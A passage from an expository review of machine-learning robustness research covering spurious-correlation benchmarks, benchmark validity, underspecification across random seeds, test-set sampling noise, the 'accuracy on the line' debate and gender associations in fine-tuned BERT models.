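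The other common benchmarks use datasets built for other purposes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender as recorded by an annotator. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation words such as "never" and "nothing" to produce contradictions, so these words predict the label "contradiction". The smallest of its six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples and consists of pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, with eight attributes for mentions of identities such as "female", "Muslim" or "Black".

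### Results of standard training

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) report recent figures for standard training. The table lists these figures beside the original results. The image models are mostly ResNet-50 networks, and the text models are versions of BERT, a language model from 2018.

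| Benchmark | Source | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Li and colleagues | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | Liu and colleagues | 90.7% | 64.9% |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation | Liu and colleagues | 74.8% | 46.4% |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Li and colleagues | 95.6% | 47.2% |
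| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI | Li and colleagues | 82.1% | 68.1% |
| CivilComments | Li and colleagues | 92.3% | 57.1% |

On every benchmark the worst group scores at least 14 points below the average, and on CelebA it does worse than random guessing. But the networks use more than the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, as in the cow example, a rule based only on the background would average 95% on the training mix and score 0% in its worst group. The original network beat both figures, so it must have learned something about the birds as well. Even at 100% correlation, where the training set contains no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, the worst group scored 46.4%. Most networks in this literature start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and these weights may already include features that distinguish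 one bird from another.

The worst-group scores for Waterbirds range from 60.0% to 72.6%, although the task is the same. Much of the variation probably comes from choices about training that hardly affect the average. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds in several ways:

| Standard training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
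| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| 300 passes, usual weak penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Best settings from a search | 97.0% | 63.7% |

The averages differ by 3.5 points and the worst-group scores by 57. After one pass through the training data, the network behaved much like the background rule, which is consistent with theories of early training. After 300 passes, it correctly classified all the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60% of new waterbirds on land. This fits the idea that large networks memorise exceptions.

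Authors also differ in which version of a network they report results for. Li and colleagues use the network at the end of training, whereas Yang and colleagues' benchmark lets researchers choose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Choosing this way requires group labels and favours versions that happen to rely less on the spurious feature.

Differences in how the average is computed can explain the 90.7%. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows the original convention of weighting groups by their training shares. Liu and colleagues probably do not. At 100% correlation, two groups are missing from training and would have no weight under that convention. The average would then cover only birds on matching backgrounds, which networks usually classify well, so their average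 of 74.8% is hard to explain unless the mismatched birds count too. If the 90.7% comes from the same balanced test set, it does not mean that this network was worse overall than the ones that averaged 97.3%.

Some baseline results may be copied from earlier papers rather than rerun. Li and colleagues report the spread over ten random seeds for their own method but not for standard training, so their standard training result may be one of these. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes adapting earlier methods' code for two datasets that had no published results, which implies that its other baselines come from the literature. A difference of a few points between a new method and an old baseline may therefore reflect different training settings.

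### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

If these benchmarks all measure resistance to spurious correlations, a method that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) tested this using results published by Yang and colleagues, computing the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies for each pair of benchmarks.

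Methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two most popular image benchmarks, were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a benchmark of 60 object classes in six kinds of context, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only the last layer of a network, was the second-worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues ruled out the explanation that one of these two benchmarks had become too easy to separate the methods, because scores varied about as much on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points). They found similar disagreement in WILDS, another collection of benchmarks.

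The reversal on NICO++ is uncertain because the test groups are small. Sixty classes and six contexts make 360 groups, and the test set has 17,483 images, or about 49 per group. With 49 images and an accuracy near 38%, the standard error is about seven points, more than the spread between methods. All methods are tested on the same images, so they share part of this error, but chance could still change their order. The winner on Waterbirds also varies between experiments. In Bell and colleagues' own experiments, a different method, which trains on mixtures of examples, came first.

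They went on to propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training must fail on it, meaning that accuracy differs between groups. They measured this by the standard deviation of a standard network's group accuracies ("ERM failure").
- It must separate methods from each other, which they measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods ("discriminative power").
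- It must agree with benchmarks that measure something similar, and agree less with those that do not ("convergent validity").

A measure of what a benchmark tests must account for how easily the model can learn the label and the spurious feature, as well as how often they occur together. A network that sees only greyscale images cannot use a correlation between colour and label, however strong. On CelebA, Li and colleagues found that standard training scored 47.2% in the worst group when the network predicted hair colour and gender was the spurious feature. When they swapped the two features, keeping the same photographs, groups and correlation, it scored 90.6%.

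Bell and colleagues therefore train two models. One uses standard training, and the other gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which discourages use of the spurious feature. Their statistic K compares the two on the worst group of the test set:

K = log [ P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, standard model) ].

For a single photograph to which the reweighted model gives the correct label with probability 0.8 and the standard model with probability 0.3, this is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 1. A high K means that much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA raised K, and adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds lowered it. K was 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

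A benchmark has convergent validity if its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. The last column of the table shows how steeply it falls, so higher values are better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
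| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition with altered backgrounds, met none of the requirements. MultiNLI met the first two but not the third. Bell and colleagues stress that this is a criticism of how researchers use MultiNLI, since its creators designed it to test language understanding. NICO++ had a K of −0.47, which means that reweighting made the worst group harder to predict, so spurious correlation is probably not the benchmark's main difficulty. Yang and colleagues had reached a compatible view by examining the composition of the data. They list spurious correlation among the shifts in Waterbirds and CelebA, but not in NICO++, MultiNLI or CivilComments, where some attributes or classes are rare. Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore test different things, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

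The first two requirements are hard to dispute. The evidence on the third is weaker, because each slope is estimated from only a few benchmarks. Only one of the benchmarks compared with MultiNLI consists of text, so MultiNLI's slope must depend largely on comparisons with image benchmarks, yet Bell and colleagues warn against comparing a K computed with BERT to one computed with ResNet-50. The method also needs group labels, and it cannot detect a flaw that the benchmarks share.

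Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. Of the three selection rules they compared, this one gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but the gains were modest. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, it achieved a worst-group accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks.

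### Newer benchmarks

Later papers have mostly used the established datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments widely adopted and tests on all four. *Discovering Latent Groups* still used CelebA in 2026, although Bell and colleagues had argued against anyone using it because its binary gender labels could reinforce harmful views. But the idea of checking benchmarks against each other has spread beyond this field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent validity and its counterpart, discriminant validity, to 56 AI benchmarks.

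Waterbirds may be nearing the end of its usefulness. Liu and colleagues trained and tested a standard network on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and it scored 85.6% in its worst group. Several published methods score higher than this with the backgrounds present, up to 89.7%, and Liu and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned their methods to the benchmark. That is possible, but 85.6% is not a true upper limit, because a method could legitimately exceed it by correcting for class imbalance. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set, so a standard network may favour landbirds even without backgrounds.

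Newer benchmarks use more complicated correlations. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of dog pictures, includes "many-to-many" correlations, in which several classes share several backgrounds, and tests on combinations absent from training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, standard training had a worst-group accuracy between 63.4% and 78.4% on the three one-to-one versions of Spawrious, and 72.9%, 52.7% and 50.7% on the easy, medium and hard many-to-many versions. They also used four versions of MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to 52.6% as the training and test settings grew further apart. Dharmasiri and colleagues' ten datasets include UrbanCars, which has versions with a spurious background, a spurious object beside the car, or both.

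Models are still scored on these datasets by worst-group accuracy, which can rise while precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, falls. A classifier that labels more men blond will recognise more of the blond men, but it will also label more dark-haired men blond. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. They recommend reporting other measures as well.

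### What a low worst-group score establishes

On Waterbirds, a large accuracy gap between groups is good evidence that the network relies on the background. The test set contains equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water, which differ, apart from chance, only in their backgrounds. The inference is weaker on CelebA, where blond men may differ from blond women in hair length or the style of the photograph. The network may also do badly on any small group just because it was trained on few examples of it.

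Evidence that a network relies on the background does not show why it does. The network that Liu and colleagues trained on birds alone made mistakes, so the bird was not enough to classify some images. Using the background lowers the average error on those images, as in a structural conflict, but not on images where the bird is clear. Worst-group accuracy does not separate errors on the two kinds of image.

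Showing that a pipeline is underspecified requires comparing predictors that score equally well on average. Alongside the standard network that scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group, Sagawa and colleagues trained one to minimise the loss of the worst group, which scored 97.4% and 76.9%. The averages are almost the same, but the second network is much better at recognising waterbirds on land. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on different selections of a tenth of the Waterbirds data and also found very different worst-group accuracies at similar averages. Both results show that a good average does little to determine how much a network relies on the background. But the objective or the data changed between runs, so neither result shows that a single pipeline would produce such different predictors.

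Measuring underspecification takes repeated runs of an unchanged pipeline, which benchmark papers usually report only as a spread. In Liu and colleagues' results for standard training, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points when bird type and background were 95% correlated and 6.9 points when they were 100% correlated. Underspecification would predict this increase, because at 100% no training image shows a bird on the wrong background. However, for a method that concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, the standard deviation fell from 7.1 points to 2.2.

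## Does the same pipeline return models that behave differently?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* claims that underspecification is a key obstacle to training models that behave as intended in deployment, and that the problem is widespread and matters in practice. Showing that it is widespread requires experiments on realistic pipelines, because a single worked example can establish only that the mechanism exists.

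### Retraining and stress tests

The experiments follow one protocol. D'Amour and colleagues train the same pipeline many times with a small change that ought not to matter, usually a new random seed. They confirm that the resulting predictors perform almost equally well on the held-out test. Then they run stress tests, which check behaviour that the held-out test does not. They use three kinds:

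- A stratified evaluation divides a test set by some attribute and compares performance across the parts. Worst-group accuracy comes from an evaluation of this kind.
- A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs.
- A contrastive evaluation modifies individual inputs and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For example, moving the same cow from grass to sand should not change the answer.

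A contrastive evaluation can isolate a single feature, whereas a shifted evaluation usually changes many at once. A stratified evaluation needs no new data, but its results are noisier because each group is smaller.

If the predictors differ on a stress test, D'Amour and colleagues compare the size of that variation with the variation on the held-out test. They also check whether the differences are systematic or noise, and whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. If it does, a practitioner could keep the model with the best held-out score.

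### An epidemic model

The simplest example involves no spurious feature at all. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, whose shares are S, I and R. An infected person transmits the disease at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average:

dS/dt = −βSI,  dI/dt = βSI − I/D,  dR/dt = I/D.

The task is to predict the course of an epidemic from its early case counts. At that stage almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β and D separately.

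For example, two different pairs of values both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, at which infections double every three and a half days.

| | β = 0.3, D = 10 | β = 0.7, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People each case infects at first (βD) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Growth rate once 10% are no longer susceptible | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 94% | 51% |

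Infections peak when βS = 1/D, because new infections then equal recoveries. With R₀ = βD, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, which gives the 30% and 4.5% in the table. A hospital planner would need more than six times as many beds for the first peak as for the second.

Suppose the outbreak begins with ten cases in a city of a million. After 30 days, both models predict roughly 4,000 current infections and differ by about 4%, which ordinary errors in counting cases would hide. Holding out some of those 30 days as a test set would not help tell the models apart, because both fit the held-out days equally well.

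The values of β and D that training returns therefore depend on where it starts. Under plain gradient descent, the slope of the loss with respect to D is 1/D² times its slope with respect to β. If D starts at 10, this factor is 1/100, so training adjusts β until the growth rate is right and leaves D almost unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues show that different distributions of starting values lead to different distributions of predicted epidemics. A clinical estimate of how long patients stay infectious would identify the right values, as would data collected once the epidemic slows.

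### A network with random features

The epidemic model has only two parameters. To study underspecification in a model closer to a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer:

f_W(x) = θᵀσ(Wx).

Here x is the input and W is a matrix of random weights, which the seed fixes and training never changes. The network applies the nonlinear function σ to each hidden unit, and training fits the output weights θ to the data. Each seed therefore gives the network a different set of random features to combine.

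In a large network of this kind, predictors with different W have almost the same risk on the training distribution. But D'Amour and colleagues construct a mild shift in the inputs that can roughly triple the risk of the predictor with one particular W, while raising the risk of a predictor with an independently drawn W much less. An intuitive explanation is that each network makes its remaining errors along its own directions in the input space. In a space of many dimensions, one network's directions are nearly perpendicular to another's, so a shift along them affects the other network much less.

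This proves that equal risk on the training distribution does not guarantee equal risk on nearby distributions. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because the shift depends on the network it harms, whereas a hospital's scanners are not chosen to exploit a particular model's weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary shifts also give the predictors different risks.

### Fifty image classifiers

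D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet's own test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers also took one large BiT (Big Transfer) model, already trained on 300 million other images, and made 30 versions that differed only in fine-tuning, the stage when training continues on data for the task. These versions averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

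Two shifted evaluations served as stress tests. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet's test images, here at high strength. ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations in percentage points in brackets.

| Test | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
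| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The result is clearest on pixelated images, where the accuracy of the ResNet-50 models varied about 22 times as much as on clean images. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 such models would be about 11 percentage points apart, from around 14% to 25%. A user who trained only one model would not know where in that range it fell. Pre-training on more data, as with the BiT models, raised accuracy everywhere and reduced the variation on pixelated images, but the BiT models varied more than the ResNet-50s on images with altered contrast.

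D'Amour and Heller describe the variation on some stress tests as orders of magnitude greater than on standard validation. This is true of the variance, which is about 480 times as large for pixelation, but the standard deviation, which is 22 times as large, gives a better idea of what a user would notice. They also plot one arbitrarily chosen network across four corruptions to show that a good result on one does not imply a good result on another. They found substantial variation in every domain where they ran the experiment, including language and medicine.

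Accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only 0.2 points among the ResNet-50 models, so D'Amour and colleagues also compared individual predictions. Pairs of ResNet-50 models predicted different labels for 16.0% of ImageNet images but 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For the BiT models, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%.

Models trained with different seeds disagreed more on ObjectNet photographs than on ImageNet ones, mainly because they were less accurate on ObjectNet. Two models that both misclassify an image will often choose different wrong labels, because there are many to choose from. The ratio of disagreement rate to error rate rose from 0.66 on ImageNet to 0.69 on ObjectNet for the ResNet-50 models, and from 0.46 to 0.53 for the BiT models.

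### Sampling noise

Small differences between seeds may not be real, because a test set is a finite sample and two equally good models will usually get slightly different scores on it. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) developed a way to separate real differences from this noise.

Suppose the same pipeline runs many times, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. If errors on different images are independent, each image acts like a biased coin that every new run tosses again. The variance of the error rate on n images is then (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If some runs produce better models than others, errors tend to occur together, and the observed variance exceeds this amount. Jordan proves that the excess, with a small correction, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error rate:

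σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

He trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. At the longest training duration, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. The excess corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points in true accuracy. Errors on individual images also looked close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did.

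Picking a good seed therefore gains little in this setting. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The result depends on training for long enough, because networks that had made only four passes through the data had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points.

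Jordan then trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and applied the estimator to several test sets. The true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet's validation images and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a later collection meant to follow the same distribution. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, it was 0.257 points, enough that 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracies on sketches differ by more than a point. True accuracy varied much more between runs on all three of the shifted test sets he used than on ImageNet-V2. Jordan lists distribution shift as an exception to his main finding and says the cause is unknown.

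This supports D'Amour and colleagues' central claim more strongly than a comparison of raw scores could. On the training distribution, the predictors differ even less than their raw scores do, while under shift they differ in ways that noise cannot explain. However, the difference between seeds on sketches is only a quarter of a point, and a developer deciding whether to use a model on them would care far more about its average accuracy.

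The same reasoning gives a rough check on the ResNet-50 and BiT results. No term εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) can exceed a quarter, so with 50,000 test images, independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.22 points. Variation on pixelation, contrast and motion blur is well above this limit. Variation on brightness is close to it, and the ResNet-50 models' 0.2-point variation on ObjectNet could be noise alone. So the stress tests differ greatly in how much underspecification they reveal, even for the same 50 networks.

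Noise also weakens one of the checks in the protocol. A low correlation between held-out and stress-test scores is meant to show that held-out scores cannot identify the more robust models. But if the true standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy is about 0.034 points, as Jordan found for ResNet-18, only a tenth of the observed variance among the ResNet-50 models reflects real differences. The observed correlation then could not exceed about 0.3, even if true held-out accuracy determined robustness exactly. A practitioner still could not choose the best model from its held-out score, but the low correlation does not prove that true held-out accuracy and robustness are unrelated.

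The noise limit also applies to the Waterbirds results, where the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across runs was 1.5 points at 95% correlation and 6.9 points at 100%. The test set has about 640 waterbirds on land, so independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The 6.9-point figure is therefore evidence of real differences between runs, but the 1.5-point figure is not.

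### Fine-tuned models

Most models now start from weights that someone else has already trained. In some experiments, fine-tuning did not give more consistent results, even though every run started from the same weights.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task that involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimated that real differences between the trained models accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Picking the best of many runs on a validation set would therefore mostly overfit that set with the smaller model, but would find a better model with the larger one.

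The larger BERT's variation is a different problem from underspecification because its runs differ on ordinary held-out data, so developers can use the held-out test to detect and reject the bad ones. Jordan calls this variation pathological instability. It matters when interpreting stress tests because a failed training run will usually do badly on them too. The protocol's first step is therefore to confirm that the models perform equally well on held-out data.

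Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner case in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with captions, to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. They used four kinds of object: random closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs. After fine-tuning on one kind, they tested the model on new objects of that kind and on the other three.

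The best configuration was a vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles. Its median accuracy was 99.6% on new squiggles and more than 95% on each of the three unfamiliar kinds. Four of its five seeds reached nearly 100% on the unfamiliar kinds, but the fifth did substantially worse on all of them. Similarly, three of the five runs of a CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on characters scored above 80% on every kind, but the other two fell well short. No other configuration had such a gap between runs on all three unfamiliar kinds.

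Every run started from the same pre-trained weights, and Tartaglini and colleagues identify the order of the training examples as the only source of randomness. They conclude that this order can determine whether a model finds the solution that generalises. The runs fell into two separate clusters, as one would expect if two decision rules were about equally easy to learn and chance favoured one of them early in training. Tartaglini and colleagues also found that vision transformers generally judge sameness by colour or texture, and learn to compare shapes only when the fine-tuning images lack both. This helps to explain why the choice of fine-tuning images matters, but not why runs on the same images differ. Some of the low accuracies may come from a badly placed threshold between "same" and "different", since they found that models with poor accuracy on unfamiliar objects could still rank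 the pairs fairly well.

With only five seeds, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The main results report the median, which hides such failures because one bad run in five cannot move it far.

### Accuracy on the line

Another objection is that models with higher held-out accuracy may reliably do better on shifted data, in which case the held-out test constrains behaviour more than D'Amour and colleagues suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. On many data sets the points lay almost exactly on a line.

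The line appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on the horizontal axis of a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy on held-out data would have 75.8% under shift, and a model with 97.7% would have 91.9%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy under shift that the line explains.

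| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

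Changing model size, training duration or the amount of training data mostly moved models along the line instead of away from it. Miller and colleagues suggest that, where such a line holds, the model with the best held-out score is also the one to choose for the shifted data.

They also analyse a simple case theoretically. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and moves the centres a distance β in a random direction. If the classifier is chosen independently of that direction, its transformed accuracies before and after the shift lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. This is because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular classifier's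 weights, so moving the centres that way hardly affects its accuracy.

The random-feature analysis reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that the shift depends on the network. Miller and colleagues note that their line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. With the values from their simulation (α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1), and assuming the original clouds also have a width of 1, a model with 84.1% held-out accuracy falls to about 76% under a random shift but to about 58% under a shift directly against its weights. Real shifts are seldom adversarial, but they aren't independent of what models learn either. Networks trained on cows in fields will tend to rely on grass, so a shift that removes the grass is likely to lower accuracy for all of them.

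A strong correlation is compatible with underspecification. The line is fitted to models with a wide range of accuracies, while underspecification concerns differences among models with the same held-out accuracy, which appear as vertical scatter around the line. Suppose the transformed shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly as they would if most models scored between 50% and 95%. An R² of 0.99 then leaves a residual standard deviation of 0.05, or about 1.4 points for models near 80% accuracy. The variation of 0.257 points that Jordan found on sketches would be too small to see on such a plot. But it is more than seven times the true variation on ImageNet, so a line could account for it only if it magnified small differences in accuracy that much.

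Miller and colleagues found exceptions too. On CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation across pixels. This agrees with their theory that the line can fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not only their size. Corruptions also gave more regular lines for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models, so the wide variation on pixelated ImageNet images may be an extreme case among corruptions.

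The most serious exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on images from a hospital absent from the training data. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so differences between architectures and training settings must explain part of it. They suspect that the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital also contributes. Near-identical images add little information, so the effective size of a test set can be much smaller than the number of images in it.

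### Negative correlations

In a reply, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies had overlooked cases where better held-out accuracy goes with worse accuracy under shift. They use the shape of the scatter plot to diagnose what is happening. A rising line indicates a mild shift. A vertical line, where models have equal held-out accuracy but different accuracy under shift, indicates underspecification. A falling line indicates that standard training itself favours features that mislead under shift, which they call misspecification and which corresponds to structural conflict.

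Their theory uses a core feature and spurious features. The spurious features are noisy copies of the label, and the amount of noise in them differs between training and deployment. A version with one spurious feature shows how a correlation can change sign. Let the core feature equal the target plus noise of variance 1, and let the spurious feature equal the target plus independent noise of variance 0.25 in training and 4 in deployment. A predictor that puts weight w on the spurious feature and 1 − w on the core feature has an expected squared error of (1 − w)² + 0.25w² in training and (1 − w)² + 4w² in deployment.

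| Weight on spurious feature | Error on training distribution | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Increasing the weight on the spurious feature up to 0.2 reduces error both on the training distribution and in deployment. Beyond 0.2, every improvement on the training distribution makes the predictor worse in deployment. A study would therefore find a positive correlation between the two errors if it included only weak predictors, and a negative one if it included only strong predictors.

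Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed in their pre-training seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Accuracy at the new hospital varied considerably between pre-training seeds despite similar held-out accuracy, which supports D'Amour and colleagues. The seed for the last layer made little difference, presumably because only a linear classifier remained to be learned. Training that layer for longer tended to raise held-out accuracy slightly but lower accuracy at the new hospital.

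The falling trend became obvious when Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at once with an added penalty that pushes the layers to respond to different features. Some of the resulting models had higher accuracy at the new hospital and lower held-out accuracy than any model from standard training. When they kept only the standard models from the tenth pass and pooled all the pre-training seeds in one plot, the falling trend disappeared and a vertical line remained, like the one an earlier study had reported. The same pipeline can therefore look purely underspecified or partly misspecified, depending on which of its models a researcher samples.

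The models from the diversity method are weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because they show which predictors a last layer could represent, not which ones standard training would return. Teney and colleagues also found negative correlations with well-known training methods, on four of five other data sets. In Waterbirds and a collection of scientific papers sorted by date, the pass with the best held-out accuracy was not the one with the best shifted accuracy. Part of that pattern is to be expected, because two noisy scores will usually peak at different passes. But both scores vary widely across seeds, passes and methods, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

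If the plot is vertical, the held-out score cannot rank the candidate models, so selecting a model by that score neither helps nor harms. If the line falls, selecting by the score systematically favours the worse models.

Later studies found more exceptions. Teney and colleagues cite one that tried a wider range of training settings than earlier work and found a wider range of relationships, and another in which the correlation between groups changed from negative to positive at a certain point. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that mislabelled training data can be enough to reverse the correlation when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. They prove a lower bound on the error under shift for a linear classifier in this situation. Memorisation is a plausible mechanism, since a model that fits wrong labels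 has to use details other than the core feature, and those details may change in deployment. Sanyal and colleagues add that shortcuts can have the same effect by overshadowing more complex core features. Wrong labels and shortcuts are not rare in the large data sets that practitioners train models on, so a positive correlation on one benchmark is weak evidence of one on another.

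## Do language models and agents show the same problem?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues also applied their protocol to BERT. Later researchers repeated training runs of newer language models, the reward models that help train them, and agents that play simple games. Of the main studies below, only SpurLens, which examines models that read images, tests a single copy of each model.

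### BERT and gender stereotypes

Developers pretrain BERT to fill in missing words in a large collection of text, then fine-tune it for a particular task. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each network 20 times per task, again changing only the seed, which produced 100 predictors for each task.

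One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. On held-out data, the predictors' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The stress test used templates from Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. Each template yields three sentences that differ only in their subject, such as "a doctor is walking", "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". The predictor's gender association for the profession is then:

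sim(woman sentence, doctor sentence) − sim(man sentence, doctor sentence).

If a predictor rates the first pair at 2.1 and the second at 2.6, the difference is −0.5, which means the predictor associates doctors with men. Without this association, the expected difference would be zero.

D'Amour and colleagues computed this difference for many professions and correlated it with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across predictors. Employment statistics therefore account for about 9% of the variation in one predictor's associations and about 49% in another's, although the two perform almost equally well on the task. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the associations, so a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 could still have weak ones.

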